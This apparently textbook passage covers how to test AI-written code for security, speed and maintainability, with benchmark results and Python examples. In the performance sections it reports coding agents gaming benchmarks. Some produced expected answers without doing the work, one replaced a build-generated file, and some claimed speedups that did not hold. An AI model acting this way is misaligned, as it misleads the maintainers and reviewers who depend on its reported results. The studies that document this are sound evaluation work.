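1. Name what needs protection, and from whom. The money in account A needs protection from everyone except its owner. Files outside the import folder need protection from whoever supplies the archive.
2. Turn each threat into a property that must hold for every input, or into an attack test with a hostile input and an observable harm.
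3. Run the test against the working program, through an entrance that an attacker could use.
4. Have a person review what the tests leave open, above all the rules about who may do what.

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) automates the second step. A language model searches a public catalogue of software weaknesses for those that fit the task, then writes an attack test before any code exists. For a function that writes log entries, the hostile input is a message containing a line break, and the harm is that the line break survives in the log, where it could forge a second entry.

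For `transfer`, the attacker could be Bob, who owns account B and tries to take money from Alice's account A:

```python
def set_up(a_balance):
    balance.clear()
    balance.update(A=a_balance, B=50)
    owner.clear()
    owner.update(A="alice", B="bob")

def test_stranger_cannot_take_money():
    set_up(100)
    try:
        transfer("bob", "A", "B", 30)
    except Exception:
        pass
    assert balance == {"A": 100, "B": 50}
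```

The test checks whether money moved and accepts any form of refusal. A test that looks for one particular defence can reject safe code that uses another and can miss the harm. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found a file-deletion test in an older benchmark that checks for a certain error message but not whether the protected file still exists. *AuraForge* (2026), which generates security tests used to train agents, avoids testing for a particular defence by leaving known defences out of the property it gives to the test-writing agent.

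A `transfer` function that rejects every request passes the attack test, so the suite also needs a test in which Alice pays successfully. Models can write overly strict code. In one of Al Mamun and Uddin's examples, a function had to store a value in a web header without letting an attacker add extra header lines. A model with security advice in its prompt wrote code that blocked the attack but also rejected ordinary lists of preferred languages such as `en-US, en; q=0.9`.

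The attack test also needs checking. If the reviewer removes the ownership check from `transfer`, the test should fail. An attack that never reached the program, perhaps because a server did not start, provides no evidence about the program's security. Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore record each attack as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive.

### Comparing two runs for leaks

The function `transfer_leaky` from the earlier section passes the test above, because it refuses Bob, but its error messages still give away Alice's balance. Secrecy is a hyperproperty, so the test for it makes the same request with two secret balances and requires the same reply:

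```python
def what_bob_sees(a_balance, amount):
    set_up(a_balance)
    try:
        transfer("bob", "A", "B", amount)
        return "done"
    except Exception as error:
        return type(error), str(error)

def test_reply_hides_balance():
    assert what_bob_sees(100, 60) == what_bob_sees(50, 60)
```

`transfer_leaky` fails this test because it checks the balance before the caller. A version that checks the caller first passes.

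The test can reveal the leak only if the requested amount is more than one balance and no more than the other. With balances of 100 and 80, it would miss the leak, since a request for 60 is affordable in both runs. If a property-based test draws all three numbers evenly from 0 to 100, about one case in three meets this condition, so 100 cases are almost certain to find the leak.

The comparison must include everything the attacker can observe, which may include response time. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, asked an agent to rewrite the function that checks passwords in the web framework Django. For an existing user without a usable password, the agent's version returned immediately. Django's official fix does a dummy calculation in that case, so the reply takes about as long as it does for a user who doesn't exist. Without that calculation, an attacker can find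 out which usernames exist by timing the replies. Running times vary, so a test would have to compare many measurements or count the password calculations in each run.

### LSCBench: 450 tasks that never mention security

Wu and colleagues' benchmark, LSCBench, measures how often agents write secure code without being asked to. It uses 150 real vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit) in seven programming languages, 115 from public records and 35 from company software. The researchers removed the vulnerable code and asked agents to write replacements from a description of what the code should do. Each vulnerability has three tasks: filling in the affected functions, rewriting whole files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project.

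Hidden tests then check the result. Each vulnerability has an average of 11 tests of ordinary behaviour and 7 security tests, which attack the running program. The original vulnerable code had to pass the ordinary tests and fail the security tests, and the official fix had to pass both. The researchers also pasted the fix into the vulnerable code as comments, and discarded any task whose security tests then passed. Some tests in their source material had searched the program's text for certain words, so a comment could make them pass.

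Each model had one attempt per task, without internet access:

| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Secure, function tasks | Secure, largest tasks | Secure at all three sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 22.0% | 26.7% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 20.0% | 30.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 22.7% | 21.3% | 8.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.7% | 22.0% | 7.3% |
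| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 22.7% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% | 19.3% | 2.0% |

("Secure" in the last three columns also means that the code works.)

Most of the programs that passed the ordinary tests were therefore open to attack. These figures do not estimate how often agents' code is insecure in general, because every task was one where a human developer had once made the mistake, and the researchers favoured large projects and long fixes when choosing public vulnerabilities. Claude Sonnet 5.5, with Al Mamun and Uddin's tool, wrote working and secure code 92.1 percent of the time on an easier benchmark of 119 short tasks. LSCBench is a better guide for code where security matters most, such as code that handles uploads or logins.

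**Task size.** In Wu and colleagues' tests, the share of secure programs rose for three models from the smallest tasks to the largest and fell for the other three. These results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that larger tasks lower the share of working programs but not the share of secure ones. DeepSeek's secure share fell mostly because more of its programs did not work, since about 26 or 27 percent of its working programs were secure at either size. On the 52 vulnerabilities where every model produced working code at all three sizes, the number of secure programs rose from 12 to 22 for GPT-5.6 Sol and fell from 15 to 11 for GLM-5.3.

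The researchers suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to reproduce the original flaw because the surrounding code leads it to do so. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on 20 pairs of tasks in C and C++ projects. The two tasks in a pair differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. Insecure examples lowered the share of secure solutions by 35.4 percentage points on average. A reviewer should therefore check the code an agent imitated as well as the code it wrote.

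Taking more turns did not make the code safer. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest turns and had the most secure solutions, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 took about twice as many turns. Within each model, secure and vulnerable solutions mostly took about the same number of turns.

Writing many tests does not ensure that they cover security. Kimi K3 rebuilt an importer that reads settings from an archive and wrote 33 checks of its own, which covered a corrupt archive but no malicious one. The program passed all 14 hidden tests of ordinary behaviour but failed all four attack tests, because it used a loader that creates any object named in an uploaded file. An attacker could use the loader to create files on the server.

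**Unstated policies.** The type of weakness made the largest difference. Pooled over the six models, the shares of working and secure solutions were:

| Type of weakness | Works and is secure |
|---|---|
| Memory errors, such as reading past the end of a list | 34.3% |
| File paths and uploads | 24.3% |
| Injection, where the program runs input as code or commands | 23.9% |
| Rebuilding objects from untrusted data | 19.0% |
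| Access control | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | 14.6% |
| Letting a user choose what the server fetches | 2.4% |
| Revealing private information | 0.7% |

Agents do best where the defence is ordinary careful coding, such as checking that a list has entries before reading the first, and worst where it depends on an unstated rule. In one task, a server had to load a file from an address supplied by the user. The code from all six models let users read any file on the server's disk, including its list of user accounts. The official fix allows only files in one folder, a rule that the description did not state.

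In another task, a program printed its settings, and all six models let it print a password among them. Each had given the password field the same label as the fields around it. A test that ran the program twice with different passwords would have caught this, but only if someone had first listed the password as a secret.

### Whether reminders help

Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, SUSVIBES, uses 186 feature requests from Python projects. As in LSCBench, a human developer's first version of each feature had a vulnerability, and the request does not mention it. Unlike LSCBench's main runs, every prompt included a general reminder to follow good security practice. The agent with the most working solutions, SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, still left 79.3 percent of them insecure. The researchers tried two stronger instructions on it:

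| Instruction | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder only | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| The agent first picks the likely weaknesses from a list | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| The prompt names the actual type of weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |

The gains amount to five or six tasks, and both instructions reduced the number of working solutions. When the agent chose the types of weakness itself, it picked about seven per task and still often missed the right one.

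Reminders look more useful in LSCBench. Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code free of any plausible vulnerabilities, and the share of working and secure solutions rose from 24.7 to 46.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 22.0 to 37.6 for Qwen3.8-Max and from 21.3 to 38.2 for GLM-5.3. DeepSeek gained about one point. The two results are compatible because LSCBench compares a reminder with none, whereas SUSVIBES compares stronger instructions with a reminder, on an older model. The sentence is worth including because it takes almost no effort to add, but even with it most solutions stayed insecure, and the two types at the bottom of the table hardly improved.

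SUSVIBES also suggests that code is less secure when a feature spans several files. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote secure code for 15.4 percent of features in one file and 3.0 percent of those in more than two. The second figure is based on one secure solution in 33 tasks, so it is weak evidence against LSCBench's finding on size.

Newer agents have improved more at writing working code than at securing it. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, which uses an earlier 200-task version of SUSVIBES, ranks the Cursor agent with GPT-5.5 first, with 84.9 percent of its solutions working and 24.0 percent also secure. Endor Labs sells security tools, so it has an interest in low scores. But *Recall not reasoning*, by its researcher Compagna (2026), reports that some agents scored too high because they had found leftover files or remembered the project's own fix.

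### What static analysis gets wrong

A static analyser searches code for risky patterns without running it. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) used one to look for silent failures, which are patches that pass the functional checks but are insecure. They ran seven agent systems on 150 Python tasks and got 1,030 usable results. The analyser Bandit and a score based on similar patterns flagged 252 patches that had passed the functional checks. The researchers read these patches and rejected 82, about a third, as false alarms. In some, the risky pattern appeared only in test code, and in others a safeguard already made it harmless.

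Of the 170 confirmed failures, 48.2 percent lacked a necessary defence, 30.6 percent contained a new vulnerability, and 21.2 percent had a defence an attacker could bypass. One agent guarded file paths by comparing text, much as the plexus-utils developers did in 2016. Agents assigned to review the work rarely noticed the flaws.

The study explains kinds of failure better than it measures how common they are. The researchers chose tasks to cover a variety of failures, ran no attacks, and used only GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. Even the human verdicts were uncertain, since two researchers who judged the same 35 cases agreed on 28. Its design also differs from the benchmarks in what the agent knew:

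| | LSCBench | SUSVIBES | Silent-failure study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 450, in seven languages | 186, in Python | 150, in Python |
| What the agent knew about security | Nothing, except in the reminder runs | A general reminder | Insecure code to rewrite, or a named vulnerability to repair |
| How the researchers judged security | Attacks on the running program | Security tests from the projects, revised by experts | Static analysis, a pattern score and human review |

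A static analyser can also miss flaws, and Bai and colleagues could not count how many it missed. The fault in `transfer_anyone` is a missing check, and the code that is present is ordinary arithmetic, so an analyser has no risky pattern to find. Analysers are more useful when the danger is a visible call, such as one that passes user input to the system's command line. In the study's most common failure, with 42 cases, the agent kept a dangerous call of this kind that was already in the code. An analyser can find such calls even in lines that no test runs, but someone still has to read its warnings.

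### Security tests are input-output tests too

An attack test is an input-output test, because it has a chosen input and an expected result. Once somebody has thought of the name `../target_EVIL/f`, a test for it takes a line or two, and a successful attack proves that the program has a flaw. Such tests still cannot express the security requirement, because it covers every name that any attacker might think of and a failed attack rules out only that attack.

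Iranmanesh and colleagues took 101 known vulnerabilities and had one agent write a working attack and another repair the program until the attack failed. The first agent then attacked the repaired program, and in 41 percent of runs it found a different attack that exploited the same weakness. Adding each new attack to the tests and repairing again helped, but the final patches blocked only 84.7 percent of a separate set of attacks that the official fixes block. A single round of repair by Claude Code blocked 78.1 percent. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, likewise found that programs which passed every visible security test could still be vulnerable to kinds of attack that those tests left out.

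A property-based test can try many attacks at once. For the importer, the property is that no file outside the folder changes, which is a frame condition. Random letters would almost never form a dangerous name, so the generator should combine suspicious pieces. Suppose each name consists of two pieces followed by `f`, drawn from `..`, `.`, `a`, `target` and `target_EVIL`. Then one name in 25 is `../target_EVIL/f`, and 100 cases have a 98 percent chance of including it. The test can generate this attack only because someone thought to add a folder whose name begins with `target`.

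With some designs, a reviewer doesn't have to guess the attacks. In one LSCBench task, a program had to run a system command containing paths supplied by users. Two models built the command as a single string for the command line to interpret, so a path containing a semicolon could add a second command. The other four models passed the paths as separate items, which the command line never interprets. A reviewer can see from reading that code that no path can add a second command, which no list of test paths could establish. For injection of this kind, the reviewer should ask for code whose safety follows from a short argument about every input.

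The unstated policies are harder, because a person has to decide which files a server may read and which fields are secret. Asking the agent to review its own code can help find the remaining flaws. Sun and colleagues asked agents to look for bugs in vulnerable code that the agents had just written, and the agents identified the flaw in 69.9 percent of cases. The test covered only code known to be vulnerable, so it does not show how often agents raise false alarms.

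## Measuring speed and resource use

As `transfer_scan` showed, a slow program can return the right results. Returned values also don't show how much memory or energy a program used, or whether it left connections open. A reviewer who cares about these has to measure them.

Suppose the bank must reject a batch of payments if two of them have the same reference. Both of these functions find the duplicates:

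```python
def duplicate_pairwise(refs):
    for i in range(len(refs)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(refs)):
            if refs[i] == refs[j]:
                return True
    return False

def duplicate_set(refs):
    seen = set()
    for ref in refs:
        if ref in seen:
            return True
        seen.add(ref)
    return False
```

They give the same answer for every batch, but `duplicate_pairwise` compares each reference with every later one. If all *n* references are different, that takes

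*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

comparisons. A test with 10 payments needs 45, and a real batch of 100,000 needs about 5 billion. At 50 nanoseconds per comparison, the test takes about 2 microseconds and the real batch more than four minutes. `duplicate_set` looks up each reference once. At 100 nanoseconds per lookup, it finishes the real batch in a hundredth of a second.

### Why a time limit is a crude substitute

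A time limit on the 10-payment test would not help, because both functions finish long before any limit a tester would choose. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent-written test with the same problem. It allowed 100 milliseconds for a function that finds the common folder of 100 file paths. The old code, which the agent was supposed to speed up, took about 41 microseconds. The limit was over 2,000 times that, so the test passed with or without the fix.

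In another case, an agent reported cutting a calendar function's running time from 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds and added a test with a 2-second limit. That test would catch a return to the old code, but the new code could take 28 times as long and still pass. A limit of 80 milliseconds would catch smaller slowdowns, but it would also fail whenever the test machine was busy.

Counting steps avoids this problem, since the number of comparisons or database queries does not depend on how busy the machine is. However, a count covers only the steps somebody chose to count. One agent added a cache for a user's name to speed up a slow page. Its test requested the name twice and checked that only one request got past the cache. The test never displayed the page, so it could not show whether the page had become faster.

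### Testing how cost grows

A better test runs the code at several sizes. If the time for *n* records is roughly *c* × *n*ᵏ, doubling *n* multiplies the time by 2ᵏ. With the timings assumed above, the two functions give:

| References, all different | `duplicate_pairwise` | `duplicate_set` |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 ms | 0.1 ms |
| 2,000 | 100 ms | 0.2 ms |
| 4,000 | 400 ms | 0.4 ms |
| 8,000 | 1,600 ms | 0.8 ms |

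Each doubling of the batch size multiplies the times in the first column by four, so *k* is 2. A batch of 100,000 is 12.5 times the size of the batch in the last row, so it should take 12.5², or about 156, times as long, which is 250 seconds. A test lasting about two seconds therefore predicts the four-minute delay. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) describes a tool that automates this by enlarging the inputs, measuring time and memory, and fitting a curve to the results.

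Timings on small inputs can favor code that is slower on large ones. With these timings, `duplicate_pairwise` is faster for fewer than five references. Qi and colleagues found the same effect in a Java library where an agent had replaced a simple search with a binary search. The binary search was 9 percent slower on the four keys in the agent's own test but 4.8 times faster on 600 keys.

Running time depends on the content of the input as well as its size. If the first two references in a batch of 100,000 are the same, `duplicate_pairwise` stops after one comparison. It is slow when the batch has no duplicates, which is also the ordinary case. According to *Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025), models asked for inputs that slow a program down often just make the inputs longer, which can miss such cases.

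### A budget, a workload and enough runs

Before measuring, the reviewer needs a workload, meaning the inputs to measure on, and limits on time and memory. For the bank, the workload could be the largest batch of the past year, and the limits could be one second and 200 megabytes on a specified type of server. Without limits, an agent can't tell when the code is fast enough, and it may add complicated code to save time that nobody would notice.

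The next problem is noise. Suppose an old version of a program takes 100 milliseconds on average and a new one takes 105, but other work on the machine makes individual runs vary by about 10 milliseconds either way. Five runs of each might give:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version (ms) | 108 | 95 | 102 | 117 | 93 | 103 |
| New version (ms) | 99 | 112 | 96 | 104 | 109 | 104 |

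Someone who ran each version once would conclude that the new one is 8 percent faster. After five runs they look almost equal, and the 5 percent slowdown is still hidden. If the variation is random, with a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, the number of runs needed is easy to work out:

| Runs of each version | Chance that the slower version looks faster | 95% margin of error on the difference |
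|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | ±28 ms |
| 10 | 13% | ±8.8 ms |
| 30 | 3% | ±5.1 ms |
| 100 | 0.02% | ±2.8 ms |

Even 30 runs leave a margin of error slightly larger than the slowdown. An 80 percent chance of detecting the slowdown requires about 63 runs of each version. *AdapBench* (Koch, Heisterberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that, for this reason, one run can be enough for an ordinary test but not for a speed measurement.

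Running the old and new versions in pairs reduces noise in the measurements. If all the old runs come first and the machine then becomes busy, the new version looks slower than it is. Koch and colleagues run both versions in the same environment and shuffle the order of the benchmarks. They resample the measurements many times to estimate a range for the true change, and report a change only if the whole range lies outside ±3 percent.

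Checking benchmark results along the way and stopping once they look good enough produces false alarms. An agent makes this mistake when it reruns a benchmark until it shows a gain. AdapBench avoids it by starting with a stake of 1 and betting, measurement by measurement, against the assumption that the change is within 3 percent. If the assumption is true, the stake does not grow on average, so a large stake is strong evidence however often somebody checks. For a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the stake has to reach 40. A change of 7.9 percent reached this threshold after 108 of 1,490 planned measurements, but a change of 3.2 percent was too close to the 3 percent boundary to decide early.

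The average is not always the right thing to compare. If 98 of 100 payments take 50 milliseconds and two take 2 seconds, the mean is 89 milliseconds, the same as if every payment took 89. The two customers who waited would disagree. A budget such as "99 percent of payments finish within 200 milliseconds" catches the difference. (A limit on the mean is also the hyperproperty from an earlier section, which any sample can only estimate.)

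### The machine is part of the result

Settings outside the source code can matter more than the code. In *Accelerate Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied only how they built and ran one version of GROMACS, a program that simulates molecules. Its speed ranged from 0.29 to 2.12 times that of the original setup. One setting was the fastest with four threads but slower than the original with one thread. In another program, an agent's code took 1.5 seconds with four threads but 11 minutes with the default number, because the program detected all 192 processors of the host machine.

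Measuring the old version against itself is an easy way to find out how far to trust a setup. When Liu and colleagues did this with 32 programs, the measured speeds ranged from 0.923 to 1.017 times the original, so an apparent slowdown of 7 percent on that setup could be measurement noise.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, checked whether performance gains carry over from one machine to another. They studied GSO, SWE-Perf and SWE-fficiency, three benchmarks in which agents try to speed up real projects and reference patches show that the tasks can be done. They reran the reference patches three times on each of four types of Google Cloud machine, then applied each benchmark's own rule for accepting tasks. GSO generally requires a speedup of at least 1.2 times on every test, SWE-Perf a statistically supported gain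 above 5 percent, and SWE-fficiency a gain more than twice the size of the noise.

| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Reference patch faster in all 12 replays | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Benchmark's own rule met in all 12 replays | 39 | 11 | 411 |
| Median change in running time | −54.20% | −0.03% | −56.04% |
| Typical variation between replays, in percentage points | 3.81 | 1.41 | 2.41 |

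SWE-Perf had the least noise of the three, but it did badly because most of its patches made almost no difference to speed, so small variations could turn a gain into a loss. Chen and colleagues suggest that the differences were small because SWE-Perf measures speed on the projects' existing unit tests, which rarely put much load on the code. GSO's 39 looks worse than it is, since 91 of its patches were still faster on every machine and many missed a strict threshold on at least one.

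Judging by the table, a patch that halves the running time will probably help on other machines too, but a 3 percent gain on one laptop may exist only there. Such a small gain is rarely worth extra code unless somebody has repeated the measurement on the machines that will run it.

A few tasks can dominate a score built on such measurements. SWE-fficiency combines the results of its 498 tasks so that one failed task can weigh as much as 1,000 tasks on which the agent matched the reference. In the eight submissions that Chen and colleagues examined, the worst ten tasks carried 58.5 to 82.8 percent of the weight. Among those eight submissions, GPT-5 ranked second on SWE-fficiency and seventh on GSO.

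### Memory, connections and energy

A faster program may use more memory or processor time. Unlike `duplicate_pairwise`, `duplicate_set` keeps every reference in memory. Splitting a 10-second job among four processors might finish it in 3 seconds but use 12 seconds of processor time.

Pull requests seldom report resource use. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 performance pull requests by agents with 1,130 by people. About half of those that offered some evidence gave no measurement. Memory figures appeared in 17 percent of the agents' requests and 19 percent of the people's, and energy or cost figures in under 1 percent of either. Caching stores results to avoid computing them again, so it normally uses more memory. Yet of 96 caching or buffering changes with a measured gain in speed or data access,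 only 29 included a memory figure, and memory use had gone up in 17 of those.

Resource leaks are hard to see because each one is small. Suppose a payment function opens a database connection and closes it on its last line. If the recipient doesn't exist, an error skips that line and the connection stays open. A test with one failed payment leaks one connection, which closes when the test program ends. If the database allows 100 connections and one payment in 1,000 fails this way, the server runs out of connections and stops working after about 100,000 payments.

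A long run exposes the fault. In this test, `failed_payment` pays a missing account and catches the error:

```python
def test_failed_payments_release_connections():
    for _ in range(100):           # let any connection pool fill up
        failed_payment()
    before = open_connections()
    for _ in range(1_000):
        failed_payment()
    assert open_connections() == before
```

The warm-up matters because many programs harmlessly keep a few connections open for reuse. It matters for memory too, where the trend is more useful than the level. A program that uses 210 megabytes after 10,000 requests, then 214 and 214 after the next two batches of 10,000, has probably filled a cache. One that uses 210, 230 and 250 megabytes at the same points is leaking about 2 kilobytes per request, or 2 gigabytes over a million requests.

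The long run has to include the code path that leaks, because successful payments would never reveal this leak. A static analyser can help find paths that skip the line that closes the resource. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) reports that one such analyser found unclosed files and connections in code from several models, including 54 cases from Claude Sonnet 4. Those models are old now, but the check takes very few resources to run.

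Energy is the hardest to measure, and there is little evidence on it. *Energy-Efficient Code Generation Using Large Language Models* (2026) reviews 18 studies, nine of which compared generated code directly with code written by people. Eight of the nine found that the generated code did no better, and the other had mixed results. The review also reports that generating a set of programs used 9.2 kilowatt-hours and running them used 1.1. Asking an agent to save energy therefore reduces total energy use only if the program will run often enough for the savings to exceed what the agent used.

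### Correct programs that are barely faster

Accelerate Bench measures how much agents can speed up programs when asked to. Liu and colleagues gave each of 16 agents eight hours per task to make 32 scientific programs faster without changing what the programs compute. The score for a task is the share of running time saved, so a correct program that runs twice as fast scores 50 percent, and one that is wrong or no faster scores zero.

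Of the 512 resulting programs, 472 were correct, and 346 of those were at least 1.25 times faster than the original. Correctness was not enough to rank the agents, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra were both correct on all 32 tasks but scored 67.4 and 37.9 percent, respectively. Claude Sonnet 5.5 at least doubled the speed on 23 tasks, compared with eight for GPT-6.1 Terra. Kimi K3 was correct on only 28 tasks but scored 42.5 percent, higher than GPT-6.1 Terra, although repeated runs vary enough that a gap of under five points may be chance.

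Some of the wasted effort came from changing code that didn't matter. One agent improved a multiplication routine but found that the finished program was unchanged, because it called a different routine. Measuring the whole job reveals this problem, whereas timing the routine alone would have shown a gain. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *PerfAgent* that agents often miss the real bottleneck or stop at the first modest improvement. After each attempt, their system shows the agent where the program spends its time and prompts it to continue. With GPT-5.1, it matched the human speedup on 39.2 percent of GSO's tasks, compared with 19.6 percent for a standard agent using the same model.

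Correct bug fixes also vary in speed, even when the task doesn't ask for fast code. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) compared correct patches by four models and the original developers for 262 issues, and found measurable differences in speed for at most 42 percent of the issues. The models that fixed the most issues tended to write slower patches. The study measured speed on the fail-to-pass tests, so it may have missed differences that appear only on large inputs.

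### Performance fixes that maintainers merged

Although benchmarks at least measure speed, maintainers of real projects often merge performance fixes without measuring it. Qi and colleagues collected 1,262 performance fixes that six agents had submitted to open-source projects up to October 2025. Only 11 percent included a performance test or benchmark. In one case, the owner of an audio project merged a fix four minutes after it appeared. The fix was supposed to store the result of a calculation for reuse, but the code never stored it, so the program still gave correct results but repeated the calculation as before.

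To find out how often the promised gains were real, the researchers rebuilt 30 merged fixes and ran the old and new versions alternately, 12 times each, at three sizes. They counted a gain as real only if it was at least 5 percent at the largest size and chance could not explain it. If the agent had claimed a specific gain, the fix also had to reach that figure.

Eighteen fixes met this standard. Three were faster, but by less than claimed, six showed no clear gain, and three were slower. The researchers chose small, self-contained fixes that were easy to run, so the failure rate may be lower among larger fixes.

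In a rerun of 23 fixes that maintainers had rejected, the claimed gain held up in six. The rejected fixes went through a rougher test, with three runs each and mostly improvised workloads, so this result does not show that maintainers can tell good fixes from bad.

The tests that came with the merged fixes ran on the old code in 28 cases and passed in 17 of them, so those 17 could not have shown that anything had improved. A more serious problem is that 14 of the 30 fixes changed the program's behaviour on inputs their tests didn't cover. For example, the binary search in the Java library failed to find a key if someone had added the keys in descending order. For a performance patch, a reviewer should therefore ask for a measurement that fails on the old code and passes on the new. A property-based test can use the old version as its model, since the old and new versions should agree on every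 input.

### Speedups that work only on the benchmark

A very large gain deserves more suspicion than a small one. In *PERFOPT-Bench*, Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 12 optimization tasks to seven combinations of a model and an agent program. Some results were implausibly large, including an apparent speedup of 492.8 times. When the researchers read the agents' work, they found seven cases of benchmark-specific shortcuts. Some programs produced the expected answers without doing the work, and one agent had replaced a file that the build process creates. After the researchers removed these results and reran most of the affected tasks under stricter instructions, no accepted speedup exceeded 24 times. The audit relied on one expert and covered only suspicious results, so it may have missed subtler shortcuts.

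Whether an optimization is a shortcut or good engineering depends on what the program is for. Suppose the bank's benchmark is a batch of 100,000 different references in increasing order. An agent could first check whether the references are in strictly increasing order, which rules out duplicates, and use the set only if they are not. That function is right for every batch and saves memory if the bank's actual files also arrive sorted. Another agent could return `False` whenever a batch contains exactly 100,000 references. This is much faster still, and it passes both the 10-payment test and the benchmark.

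Cui and colleagues would count a gain only if it holds on different data. For the bank, that means measuring on a batch from another day, a batch in a different order, and a batch with a duplicate near the end. The reviewer should keep these batches hidden from the agent, because an agent that can see how it will be measured can optimize for that measurement.

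## Judging whether the code can be maintained

Maintainability concerns changes that nobody has made yet, so no run of today's program can show it. Both of these versions of `transfer` record each payment in a log for its kind (card, salary, bill or other) and then move the money:

```python
def transfer_repeated(src, dst, amount, kind):
    if kind == "card":
        if amount < 0 or amount > balance[src]:
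            raise ValueError("invalid amount")
        logs["card"].append((src, dst, amount))
    elif kind == "salary":
        if amount < 0 or amount > balance[src]:
            raise ValueError("invalid amount")
        logs["salary"].append((src, dst, amount))
    elif kind == "bill":
        if amount < 0 or amount > balance[src]:
            raise ValueError("invalid amount")
        logs["bill"].append((src, dst, amount))
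    else:
        if amount < 0 or amount > balance[src]:
            raise ValueError("invalid amount")
        logs["other"].append((src, dst, amount))
    balance[src] -= amount
    balance[dst] += amount

def transfer_shared(src, dst, amount, kind):
    if amount < 0 or amount > balance[src]:
        raise ValueError("invalid amount")
    if kind not in ("card", "salary", "bill"):
        kind = "other"
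    logs[kind].append((src, dst, amount))
    balance[src] -= amount
    balance[dst] += amount
```

The two versions produce the same balances, log entries and errors for every input, at practically the same speed, so no test of their behaviour can distinguish them.

Now the bank lets customers overdraw their accounts up to an agreed limit. In `transfer_shared`, a developer replaces `balance[src]` in the check with `balance[src] + limit[src]`, and the change is complete. In `transfer_repeated`, the developer has to make the same edit in four places. If the developer has a 5 percent chance of overlooking each place, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. A test that overdraws an account with a card payment would still pass if the developer missed the check for salaries.

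However, this advantage depends on the change. If a new rule lets only card payments use the overdraft, `transfer_repeated` needs one edit in its card branch, while `transfer_shared` needs a new condition. Judging maintainability therefore means guessing what the next change will be and who will make it.

### Three ways to judge it

Static measures are numbers that a tool computes from the code's text without running it. The best known is cyclomatic complexity, the number of decisions in a function plus one. `transfer_repeated` has three decisions about the kind of payment, four balance checks and an `or` in each check, so its complexity is 3 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 12. `transfer_shared` has one balance check, one `or` and one decision about the kind, which gives 4. (Tools that ignore `or` give 8 and 3.)

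Such a count takes a fraction of a second, but it misses a lot. For example, renaming `amount` to `x7` makes the code harder to read but leaves the complexity at 4. The same code can also score well on one measure and badly on another. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared code by 20 models with the original developers' code on tasks that the models had solved. Fifteen models scored better than the developers on Pylint, which checks conventions such as naming and line length, but all 20 scored worse on the Maintainability Index, which combines complexity with other measures.

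People can notice a misleading name or a function in the wrong file, but their time is expensive and their judgments differ. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a code-quality benchmark that took more than 20 open-source maintainers and 40 hours of work per task, yet still calls grading against a rubric subjective. Language models are cheaper judges, but their judgments vary too. The benchmark Senior SWE-Bench now uses a panel of models to reduce this variation (Ehrenberg, 2026).

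The most direct method is to have a person or agent make a further change to the code, then check whether the change works and how much effort it took. This requires a second task with its own tests and, ideally, a comparison with other code that does the same job. The result applies only to that change and to whoever made it, and a single attempt may succeed or fail by luck.

### CodeThread: one issue on two versions of the code

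Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, used follow-on tasks to compare agents' code with developers' code. Their method, CodeThread, turns one benchmark task into two dependent steps:

1. Take the old code from the task and delete the bodies of the functions concerned, leaving their names and parameters.
2. Have a language model describe what the missing code did, and have an agent restore it from that description.
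3. Run the benchmark's tests on the restored code. Keep it only if every pass-to-pass test passes and every fail-to-pass test still fails.
4. Give the same agent the benchmark's original issue twice, once on the developers' old code and once on the restored code. Grade both patches with the original tests.

The developers' old code meets the condition in step 3 by definition, so both versions meet it when the second step begins, and they differ only in who wrote the first step.

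The researchers ran four models once per task on four benchmarks. The table shows the rate at which each model solved the issue on its own code minus its rate on the developers' code, in percentage points. It covers the tasks where all four models had passed step 3. The last row pools the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
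| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |
| All four | 406 | −6.2 | 0.0 | −9.6 | −6.2 |

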